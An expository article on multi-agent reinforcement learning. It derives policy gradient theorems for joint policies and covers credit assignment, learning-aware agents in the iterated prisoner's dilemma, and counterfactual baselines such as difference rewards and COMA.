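# Multi-agent policy gradient theorems: dividing credit among agents and accounting for how they change each other's learning

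## The policy gradient for one agent, and what other agents change

A policy gradient theorem is a formula for improving an agent's behaviour in small steps. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, collects numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more. The agent's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which may be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. The theorem expresses how the agent's expected reward changes with each parameter, using only quantities that the agent can estimate by acting. The basic form dates from the 1990s and covers one agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. The multi-agent versions cover environments that several learning agents share, such as a warehouse full of robots. Improving an agent there requires estimating how much its own actions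 contributed to a joint result and how much they affect what the others learn next.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$, with parameters $\theta$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

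An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted: $G = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of $\gamma$. Either $\gamma$ is the weight the agent puts on the future, or $1-\gamma$ is the probability that the interaction ends after any given step. The agent aims to maximize the expected return $J(\theta)$.

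The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks the first action too. Their difference, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is the advantage, and it is positive when $a$ does better than the policy's average choice. Exact values are rarely available, so many methods train a second function, called the critic, alongside the policy to estimate them.

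### From the log-derivative identity to the theorem

Take first an agent that makes one decision and stops. Its expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi(a;\theta)\,r(a)$, and the gradient (the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter) is $\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a;\theta)$. In that form the agent cannot estimate it by acting, because the sum does not weight each action by how often the agent takes it. School calculus repairs this. Since the derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$, we have $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and so

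$$\nabla J=\sum_a \pi(a;\theta)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a;\theta)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the agent's own actions, so the agent can estimate it by acting and multiplying the reward by $\nabla\log\pi$, called the score function. Steps in the direction of this estimate follow the gradient on average.

Suppose there are two actions, paying 3 and 1, and a single parameter $x$, the log-odds of the first. The first action then has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the score for a unit of this type: it is $1-p$ when the unit takes the first action and $-p$ when it takes the second. At $p=0.5$ the scores are $0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the gradient is

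$$0.5\times 3\times 0.5+0.5\times 1\times(-0.5)=0.75-0.25=0.5.$$

Differentiating $J=3p+(1-p)=1+2p$ directly with respect to $x$ gives the same result, $2p(1-p)=0.5$. A gradient step with step size 0.1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.05 and the probability of the better action from 0.5 to about 0.5125.

Longer episodes need one more observation. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the starting probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each change of state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the others disappear on differentiation, and the agent needs no model of how its environment works. What remains is the return multiplied by the sum of the scores of all the actions. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and those rewards average out, which leaves each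 action paired with its own action value:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)\Big].$$

This is the single-agent policy gradient theorem. Williams proved a version, called REINFORCE, for episodes that end in a single reward. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, wrote the gradient as $\sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$, where $d(s)$ counts discounted visits to each state. They pointed out that the formula contains no derivative of $d$, even though changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. The action value at an earlier state already accounts for this effect, because it includes the rewards in the states the action leads to.

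### Baselines and critics

Without any correction, the estimate is noisy. In the two-action example, a single trial gives either $3\times0.5=1.5$ or $1\times(-0.5)=-0.5$. The average is correct, but half the time the agent takes the worse action, receives a positive reward and becomes more likely to take it again. For a unit whose rewards are always positive, Williams describes the result as a biased random walk, which has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action.

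The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the return. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s;\theta)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

With a baseline of 2 in the example, the better action gives $(3-2)\times0.5=0.5$ and the worse one gives $(1-2)\times(-0.5)=0.5$, so every trial yields exactly the true gradient. Baselines rarely achieve this, but any baseline between the two payoffs makes every step go in the right direction. The proof requires only that the baseline not depend on the action the agent has just drawn. The baseline may depend on the state and, when agents draw their actions independently, on the other agents' simultaneous actions, which some multi-agent methods rely on.

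Sutton and colleagues recommend the best available estimate of $V(s)$ as the baseline, which turns the action value in the theorem into the advantage. This baseline does not quite minimise the noise. Williams mentions simulations by Peter Dayan in which the variance-minimising baseline, which is harder to estimate, brought only a slight gain in speed.

REINFORCE uses the return that the agent collected, so every chance event later in the episode adds noise. Actor-critic methods replace most of that return with the critic's estimate. In the simplest case the advantage becomes $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the critic's value estimate. This has lower variance, but the critic's errors bias it. Albrecht and colleagues measured this trade-off over 10,000 episodes with an agent that had learned to forage in a grid world. Using more real rewards before the critic's estimate raised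 the variance and lowered the bias.

Sutton and colleagues showed that a critic adds no bias to the policy gradient if its derivative with respect to its own weights equals the policy's score function and its least-squares fit has converged. They proved that, with such a critic, bounded rewards and suitably shrinking step sizes, learning converges to a locally optimal policy in any Markov decision process, meaning any environment whose rules do not change while the agent learns.

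### Several agents in one environment

The stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, extends the Markov decision process to several agents. At each step, every agent acts, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent $i$ receives its own reward $r^i$. The agents' policies together form the joint policy. When an agent sees only part of the state, its policy can use the history of its observations. An agent's co-players are the other learners in the environment, including its rivals. Agent $i$'s expected return, $J^i(\theta^i,\theta^{-i})$, now depends on its co-players' parameters $\theta^{-i}$ as well as its own parameters $\theta^i$, so how well a policy performs can depend on who the co-players are and how they act.

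In a shared-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

For one agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With several agents, the most common solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can be suboptimal even when the agents have identical interests. Albrecht and colleagues give a game in which two agents each receive 10 if they pick the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. The agents are in equilibrium if both choose the first action or both choose the second. They are also in equilibrium if each tosses a fair coin to choose, but then each receives only 5 on average.

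### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on learning among self-interested agents starts from one mixed-motive game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use, the payoffs (first player's reward, then the second's) are:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
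|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | (1, 1) | (-1, 2) |
| First defects | (2, -1) | (0, 0) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns a reward of 2 and cooperating earns 1. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns -1. Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

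Repetition changes this, because players can respond to what happened before. A policy with unlimited memory needs a cooperation probability for every possible history, and after ten rounds there are $4^{10}$ of those, more than a million. Researchers therefore often restrict players to memory-one policies, which look only at the previous round. Five numbers specify such a policy: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The restriction is less limiting than it seems, because a player facing a memory-one opponent need only consider memory-one replies, a result of William Press and Freeman Dyson that *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) relies on. When both players use memory-one policies, the sequence of outcomes is also a Markov chain, so one can calculate the expected return and its gradient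 exactly, without sampling.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known memory-one policy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it, each receives 1 per round, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player who always defects against it gets 2 once and then 0 in every later round, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 2 and -1 in turn. Neither deviation does better than cooperating when $\gamma \ge 1/2$, so mutual tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every $\gamma$, because cooperating with a player who always defects loses 1 each time. When $\gamma$ is large enough, there are infinitely many equilibria, and a learning rule that reliably reaches an equilibrium may still reach a bad one.

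Reported scores need care, because papers choose different payoffs. Besides the set above, there are those of Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, of *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) and of the textbook:

| Source | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | -1 | 2 | 0 |
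| Foerster and colleagues | -1 | -3 | 0 | -2 |
| *Disc Game Dynamics* | 0 | -2 | 1 | -1 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | -1 | -5 | 0 | -3 |

An average of -1 per round thus means full cooperation in the second row and full defection in the third. The first three rows are the same game with a constant added to every reward, which changes neither the equilibria nor the exact gradients. The last is a different game, in which tit-for-tat is already an equilibrium at $\gamma=1/3$. All four satisfy the general conditions in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021). The conditions are that defecting against a cooperator gives the highest reward, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector, and that two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player more reward than taking turns exploiting each other.

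### Co-players that learn

If the co-players' policies stay fixed, the single-agent theory still holds, because their action probabilities merge into the probabilities of the next state and agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Once the co-players learn, that process changes over time, which is called non-stationarity. Williams had to assume a stationary environment in 1992, since the expected reward is otherwise not a fixed function of the parameters. A lone agent also faces some non-stationarity, because the values that a critic estimates shift as the agent's own policy improves, but learning co-players make it much worse. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the convergence guarantees for multi-agent learning hold only in restricted settings, some of them as small as two agents with two actions each.

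The agent also causes part of this change. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe learning as a chain of joint policies. The agents play some episodes under parameters $\theta_0$, all update to $\theta_1$, play again, update to $\theta_2$, and so on. Each co-player computes its update from episodes in which agent $i$ took part, so $\theta_1^{-i}$ depends on $\theta_0^i$, and so does every later joint policy.

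In the prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0.96$, the value in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, suppose the co-player currently always cooperates. An agent that plays tit-for-tat and an agent that cooperates unconditionally both earn 25 against it, and a gradient that treats the co-player as fixed favours defection, which would earn 50. But the co-player is learning, and the two policies give it different incentives. Against the unconditional cooperator, it can double its own return from 25 to 50 by defecting, which would reduce the agent's return from 25 to -25. Against tit-for-tat, it can do no better than keep cooperating.

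A naive learner follows its own gradient as if the co-players' policies were fixed, so it misses this effect. The derivation above dropped the environment's probabilities, which is valid only if they do not depend on $\theta$. This holds within a single episode, but over several episodes those probabilities include the co-players' later policies, which depend on $\theta_0^i$. A learning-aware agent keeps the extra terms and can use them for opponent shaping, which means steering what a co-player learns.

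### One reward, several contributors

The other difficulty arises even when the agents want the same thing. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate it with three robots collecting apples in a grid. Each robot and each apple has a skill level, and a group of robots can lift an apple only if their combined levels are high enough for that apple. All three robots try to collect at the same moment. The two on the right succeed together, the one on the left fails, and all three receive a reward of 1. To work out which robots earned it, a learner would have to understand positions, levels and the rules for lifting. This is the multi-agent credit assignment problem, which adds to the older temporal problem of deciding which past actions led to a reward. It can also arise without a shared reward. If only the two successful robots received the 1, each would still have to discover that the third had not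 helped.

Albrecht and colleagues warn that the useless attempt may be reinforced again and again. A single update can do that, but the theorem implies that an action which makes no difference has no effect on the average gradient, so the harm is added noise. In the earlier example, the agent's two actions earn rewards of 3 and 1. If a teammate independently adds 10 or 0 to the shared reward with equal probability, the agent's gradient is still 0.5, but its single-trial estimates become 6.5, 1.5, -5.5 and -0.5, and their variance rises from 1 to 18.5. Subtracting the mean reward of 7 reduces the variance only to 6.25, whereas the same kind of baseline removed it completely when the agent was alone. The remaining variance comes from the teammate's choices, and no constant baseline can remove it.

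A critic that estimates the value of joint actions can separate each agent's contribution from the others'. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of playing rock averages to zero if one ignores the opponent's move, but rock has a value of 1 against scissors and -1 against paper. The question of how to turn these joint values into a better gradient for each agent grew out of Williams's set-up, a network in which every unit is a learning agent and all units receive the same reward.

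## The theorem for a joint policy, 1992–2018

In the network that Williams studied, each unit multiplies the common reward by its own score function and adjusts its own weights, without information about which other units helped. Williams proved that the combined updates follow, on average, the gradient of the network's expected reward. The same holds for agents that share an environment, and the proof takes only a few lines given the single-agent theorem.

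### Factoring the joint policy

Suppose $N$ agents act at the same moment. In state $s$, agent $i$ draws its action $a^i$ from its policy $\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)$, which has parameters of its own. Write $a=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$ for the joint action and $\theta$ for all the parameters together. If the agents draw independently once they know the state, their probabilities multiply:

$$\pi(a\mid s;\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^N \pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i).$$

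Now treat the whole group as one agent whose action is $a$. The group has a state, a policy and parameters, so the single-agent theorem applies to it as soon as we choose a reward. Take the reward of some agent $k$, and let $Q^k(s,a)$ be agent $k$'s expected return when the group takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and everyone follows their current policies afterwards. Then

$$\nabla_{\theta} J^k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,Q^k(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)\Big].$$

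The logarithm turns the product into the sum $\sum_j\log\pi^j(a^j\mid s;\theta^j)$. Only one term of that sum contains $\theta^i$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta^i$ removes all the others:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J^k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,Q^k(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t;\theta^i)\Big].$$

In the policy gradient theorem for a joint policy, agent $i$'s gradient is the average of its own score times the value of the joint action. Computing it requires no derivative of any other agent's policy, but the value depends on every agent's action, which creates the credit assignment problem. The same argument applies to a whole episode. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), the log-probability of an episode becomes a double sum over time steps and agents, and each agent's gradient again contains only that agent's terms.

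A very small game makes the formula concrete. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. Let agent 1 choose A with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, and let each agent's parameter be the log-odds of A. Agent 1's score is $1-p$ after A and $-p$ after B. Only the two mismatched outcomes pay, so agent 1's gradient is

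$$p(1-q)(1-p)-(1-p)q\,p=p(1-p)(1-2q).$$

Agent 1's gradient is positive exactly when agent 2 chooses A less than half the time. At $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, agent 1's gradient is $0.24\times0.4=0.096$ and agent 2's is $0.21\times(-0.2)=-0.042$.

### The problem that one agent faces

Agent $i$'s score does not contain the co-players' actions, so one can average over those actions first:

$$\bar Q^i(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\,Q^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

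Replacing $Q^i$ with $\bar Q^i$ gives exactly the single-agent theorem. $\bar Q^i$ is the true action value in the ordinary Markov decision process that agent $i$ faces when its co-players' policies stay fixed. In the XOR game with $q=0.3$, the average reward is 0.7 for choosing A and 0.3 for choosing B. A lone agent with those two rewards has gradient $0.24\times(0.7-0.3)=0.096$, as before. The averages agree exactly, but the samples are noisier because the agent receives 0 or 1 each time rather than 0.7 or 0.3.

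Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019) fully proved this equivalence for networks of cooperating learners in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, and extended it to learners that act at different rates. Thomas and Barto had stated the result in 2011. According to Kostas and colleagues, the 2011 proof covered only two learners and did not show that the decision process it constructed was the one a learner faces.

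### One reward for the whole team

In a shared-reward game every $J^k$ is the same function $J$, so the agents' individual gradients, concatenated, form the gradient of $J$. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved that this equivalence holds at each step for updates computed from samples. If a central controller and a set of separate agents start with the same parameters and receive the same experience, they make identical changes to every policy. The agents need not know one another's actions, but they must all learn simultaneously.

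At $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$ the XOR team earns 0.54 on average. If both agents take a gradient step of size 1, $p$ rises to about 0.623, $q$ falls to about 0.291, and the team earns 0.551. Williams showed that even when the agents' learning rates differ, the average joint update never points in a direction that lowers the team's average reward. This guarantee holds only for small steps, and large simultaneous steps can reduce it.

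Gradient ascent leads to a local optimum, which may be poor. Peshkin and colleagues examined a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two branches. The safe branch gives each agent a reward of 5 whatever they do. On the risky branch, each agent chooses one of two actions, and both receive 10 if their actions match and -10 if they don't. If agent 2 picks the first action with probability between 0.25 and 0.75, agent 1 can expect at most 5 from the risky branch, so it has no reason to leave the safe one. Agent 2 has no reason to change its policy either, because its choice doesn't affect the reward while agent 1 stays on the safe branch. These policies form a Nash equilibrium with half the best possible reward.

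In the experiments the agents typically headed towards it at first, but all ten runs ended close to 10. The policies gave every action a probability above zero, so agent 1 still took the risky branch now and then, and agent 2 could learn from those visits. This escape depended on the form of the policy, so it is not guaranteed in general. The same paper proves that some local optima are not equilibria, because an agent could gain by jumping to a distant policy that small steps never reach.

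### Separate rewards

When agents have different rewards, the formula gives different gradients depending on whose return they climb. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 1, -1, 2 and 0, where the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected rewards are $J^1=2q-p$ and $J^2=2p-q$. Raising $p$ changes player 1's reward at a rate of -1 and player 2's at a rate of +2, so their average rises at a rate of 1/2. An agent therefore learns to defect if it climbs its own return and to cooperate if it climbs the average.

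In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a private reward and had the group maximise the long-run reward per step, averaged over all agents. Their theorem has the same form as above, with the action value of the averaged reward in place of $Q^k$. An agent can also subtract any function of the state and the co-players' actions from this action value without changing the expected gradient, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change it in the single-agent case. The counterfactual baseline is one such function.

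In practice, no agent observes the averaged reward, so Zhang and colleagues have each agent train its own critic on its own reward and then average the critic's weights with those of its neighbours on a communication network. Repeated averaging spreads information about the rewards through the network without any agent revealing its rewards or policy. They proved convergence for critics that are linear in their weights, assuming every agent sees the full state and all actions.

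The general form, with one agent's return and another agent's parameters, appears in Le and Ta (2026), *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. An agent that learns only from its own reward in effect sets the cross terms, the effects of its policy on the others' returns, to zero. In their foraging experiments, this sped up learning when there were many agents but risked settling on poor joint behaviour. A common reward kept the agents cooperating but added noise that grew with their number. Le and Ta compromise by counting agent $i$'s reward in agent $j$'s gradient only from the first moment when $j$'s action could have reached $i$ through a chain of interactions. Dropping the earlier rewards reduces noise without changing the average gradient, provided one knows or can learn which agents affect which.

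### Shared parameters

Designers often give all agents one set of parameters, which saves memory and lets each agent learn from everyone's experience. By the chain rule, the gradient is then the sum of the separate terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s_t;\theta)\Big].$$

*Coagent Networks Revisited* (2020) proves the theorem for networks whose units may share parameters. Sharing leaves the formula correct but shrinks the set of possible joint policies. In the XOR game, two agents with the same policy choose A with the same probability $\alpha$ and earn $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on average, which is at most 0.5, while agents with separate policies can earn 1.

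Fu and colleagues found the same effect in a longer game, in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait. A shared policy scored -0.64, and separate policies reached the optimum of -0.48. A shared network that receives the agent's index as an extra input also reached the optimum, since the agents can then behave differently. On a five-against-six battle in the video game StarCraft II, the median win rate was 89% for the shared network with an index, 35% without one and 44% for separate networks. On a map with ten agents, the win rates were 91%, 92% and 13%, in the same order. Separate networks can represent more policies, but each learns from less data, and with ten agents this disadvantage outweighed the benefit.

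### Partial observation

An agent that sees only part of the state can condition its policy on its own history of observations, $h^i$. The joint probability is still a product, with factors $\pi^i(a^i\mid h^i;\theta^i)$, and the proof by Peshkin and colleagues covers this case. But even with fixed co-players, the agent now faces a decision process with a hidden state, where the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

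Peshkin and colleagues tested separate gradient learners on a 6-by-5 soccer grid. Two learners played an opponent with a fixed strategy, and each saw only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. They were compared with Q-learning, which estimates action values and picks the highest, using one controller for both players. The controller seemed to find the best joint policy when it saw the whole field, but with the restricted view it sometimes converged to a good policy and sometimes to a bad one, and the separate learners did considerably better. Without the option to pass, the learners did significantly worse against a defensive opponent and a greedy one, which suggests that they had learned to rely on each other. The domain was very small, with ten runs per condition.

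Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, start from the theorem by Zhang and colleagues and point out that it assumes agents can see the global state, so it does not cover partial observation. In their method, each agent estimates the global state from messages that neighbours relay over several hops. On StarCraft, simulated football and simulated robots, it outperformed strong methods that train with global information.

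Messages help because hidden information can lower the best attainable return. The proof in *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) uses a one-step game where the right joint action depends on a state that neither agent sees. Independent agents must act with the same probabilities in every state, so they cannot match a joint policy chosen with knowledge of the state. Letting the agents coordinate their random draws would not recover the loss, because they would still lack information about the state.

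### What independent choices cannot represent

Suppose now that both agents in the XOR game see everything and want to play (A, B) half the time and (B, A) the other half. No pair of independent policies does this, because each agent would have to choose A half the time, and they would then match in half of all rounds. Independent agents that never match cannot randomise at all, because each must always avoid any action the other sometimes takes. Peshkin and colleagues give the example of a diet that is ideally vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time. If one agent chooses the drink and another the food, each with the right frequencies but independently, 18% of the meals are vodka with cereal or milk with pickles.

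Despite this limit, independent policies can achieve the best possible return in a shared-reward game where every agent sees the full history. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) gives a short proof. At each step, the expected return is a weighted average of the values of the joint actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of those values. Putting all the probability on the best joint action is therefore optimal, and independent policies can do this by having each agent always take its part of that action. In the XOR game, the agents earn 1 if agent 1 always plays A and agent 2 always plays B.

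Separate policies still limit the variety of the team's behavior, which can matter in its own right, for example when agents must adapt to new partners or to people. Gradient ascent also may not find the optimal pair of policies. In the XOR game, both gradients are zero at $p=q=0.5$, where the team earns only 0.5. This point is a saddle, so sampling noise will push the agents off it, and Fu and colleagues argue that separate policies learn an optimal solution. In larger games, gradient ascent can get stuck at local optima that are worse than the best solution.

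### Actions that depend on one another

Agents can escape the limit by choosing in sequence. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, arrange the agents in a directed graph without cycles, in which each agent sees the chosen actions of its parents before choosing its own. Writing $a^{P(i)}$ for those actions, the joint policy becomes

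$$\pi(a\mid s;\theta)=\prod_i\pi^i(a^i\mid s,a^{P(i)};\theta^i).$$

This is still a product, so the logarithm is still a sum and only agent $i$'s factor contains $\theta^i$. The derivation goes through with the parents' actions as part of the state:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A^i(s_t,a^{P(i)}_t,a^i_t)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t,a^{P(i)}_t;\theta^i)\Big].$$

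Here $A^i$ is the expected return given the actions of agent $i$ and its parents, minus the expected return given the parents' actions alone. The first expectation averages over the actions of the remaining agents, including those whose actions depend on $a^i$. The formula reduces to the one for independent agents when the graph has no arrows, and the agents can represent any joint policy when there is an arrow between every pair. Williams's network already had this structure, because one unit's output could be another's input.

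If agent 2 in the XOR game sees agent 1's choice and picks the opposite action with probability $r_A$ after A and $r_B$ after B, the return is $p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B$. This rises with both $r_A$ and $r_B$ as long as agent 1 sometimes takes each action, so learning no longer stalls at one half. Once agent 2 always picks the opposite action, the team earns 1 for any $p$, and with $p=0.5$ it plays both solutions equally often.

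Chen and Zhang proved that if such policies have a separate parameter for each table entry and converge under exact gradient ascent, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. They converge to the optimum if, in addition, every pair of agents is connected by an arrow and every combination of state and parents' actions keeps occurring. The XOR formula shows why the last condition matters. The gradient for $r_A$ is proportional to $p$, so if agent 1 stops choosing A, agent 2 stops learning how to respond to it. In their experiments with exact gradients on a small coordination game, the fully connected team consistently beat the independent one but fell short of the optimum because some combinations of state and parents' actions had almost stopped occurring.

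The drawback is that agents must communicate their actions before the others act. Chen and Zhang avoided much of this communication on two hard StarCraft maps by training with dense connections between agents and then gradually removing them. The final policies were fully independent, yet they won more often than policies trained independently from the start. The connections apparently helped mainly during training.

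Fu and colleagues tested a similar sequential policy on a four-agent version of the XOR game, in which only 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward, those where every agent chooses a different action. The sequential policy learned to use all 24, while independent policies always settled on one. They also report that sequential policies converge more slowly, particularly with many agents.

### The missing response

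Every version of the theorem differentiates with respect to one agent's parameters while holding the others' fixed, so it gives the slope of the return at one instant of learning. Kostas and colleagues state that the equivalence with a single-agent problem is restricted to fixed $\theta$. This restriction does little harm when the agents share a reward, because they all climb the same function, and with suitably shrinking steps its value converges and its gradient goes to zero. When their interests differ, there may be no common function to climb, and an agent's effect on the others' later policies can matter as much as its effect on the current return.

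Take two agents with one parameter each, $x$ and $y$, and suppose both update once, from $(x_0,y_0)$ to $(x_1,y_1)$. The effect of $x_0$ on agent 1's return after the update is

$$\frac{dJ^1(x_1,y_1)}{dx_0}=\frac{\partial J^1}{\partial x_1}\frac{dx_1}{dx_0}+\frac{\partial J^1}{\partial y_1}\frac{dy_1}{dx_0}.$$

The theorem gives both partial derivatives of $J^1$. It has no term for $dy_1/dx_0$, which measures how agent 1's present behaviour changes what agent 2 learns. In the single round of the prisoner's dilemma this derivative happens to be zero, because cooperating lowers agent 2's payoff by the same amount whatever agent 1 does. In the repeated game it is generally not zero, which is why a co-player learns different behaviour against tit-for-tat than against unconditional cooperation.

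## Counterfactual baselines: isolating one agent's contribution, 2001–2026

In a team with a shared reward, the joint policy theorem gives every agent a gradient estimate that is correct on average but noisy. A baseline that depends on teammates' actions can remove the noise they add, which no constant baseline can do. In the earlier example, where a teammate randomly adds 10 or 0 to the reward, subtracting 2 plus the teammate's contribution makes the estimate exactly 0.5, the true gradient, in every trial.

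Such a baseline estimates the reward the team would have received if one agent had acted differently and the others had acted as they did. Methods differ mainly in what they substitute for the agent's action and how they estimate the resulting reward.

### Difference rewards

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer asked how to reward each agent in a large group of learning programs so that the group does well. They wanted each agent's reward to be aligned with the team's, meaning that any change of action that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's. They also wanted it to depend mostly on the agent's own action, so that the agent can learn which actions help. Giving every agent the full team reward meets the first condition, but each agent's own effect becomes harder to detect as the team grows. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock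 options, which work better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can barely see how their work moves the share price.

Their solution belongs to a family that later papers call difference rewards:

$$D^i(a)=r(a)-r(a^{-i},c^i).$$

Here $r(a)$ is the team's reward for the joint action $a$. The subtracted term is the reward the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c^i$ while the others acted as they did. This term does not depend on $a^i$, so when only agent $i$ changes its action, $D^i$ and $r$ change by the same amount, whichever default the designer picks. If the default is a null action, the subtracted term is effectively the team's reward without the agent. The same two researchers had already named this case the Wonderful Life Utility in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world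 as if he had never been born.

The choice of default affects how noisy the signal is. Wolpert and Tumer found that, under some approximations, the best thing to subtract is the average reward over all the agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one, rather than the reward for any single action. They called the resulting reward the Aristocrat Utility. The weights depend on the agent's current behaviour, which changes as the agent learns from the new reward, so the reward is out of date as soon as the agent uses it. They avoided this problem by using a fixed, fictional default close to the average action.

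They tested the idea on a bar problem, in which players choose which nights of the week to go out, and a night is poor if too few or too many people turn up. With a default that spread a player's attendance evenly over the week, the group did well in every variant of the problem. A default of staying at home gave somewhat worse results. A default of going out every night did badly when players chose only a few nights, so a poor default can remove much of the benefit. The plain team reward was adequate for small groups but fell further behind as groups grew.

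These methods all required the reward for joint actions that the agents did not take. That reward is easy to compute in the bar problem, where the formula is known, but most environments require a simulator and one extra simulation per agent at every step.

### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra simulations with a critic. Their method, COMA, relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm has access to the full state and everyone's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history of observations, $h^i$. Only training needs the critic, so the critic can use the extra information. COMA trains one centralised critic $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the team's expected return after a joint action, and gives agent $i$ the advantage

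$$A^i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{u}\pi^i(u\mid h^i)\,Q(s,(a^{-i},u)).$$

The counterfactual baseline is the expected return if agent $i$ redrew its action from its own policy while the others' actions stayed fixed. It needs no default action. It has the form of the Aristocrat Utility and so depends on the policy being learned, but this circularity does no harm because a baseline adds zero to the expected policy gradient, whatever the current policy is.

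The counterfactual baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, and the proof is the same as for a single agent's baseline. Given their histories, the agents draw their actions independently, so we can hold the teammates' actions fixed and average over agent $i$'s alone. The baseline is then a constant, and its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. This holds even if the critic is inaccurate, so the critic's errors bias the gradient only through the first term, $Q(s,a)$.

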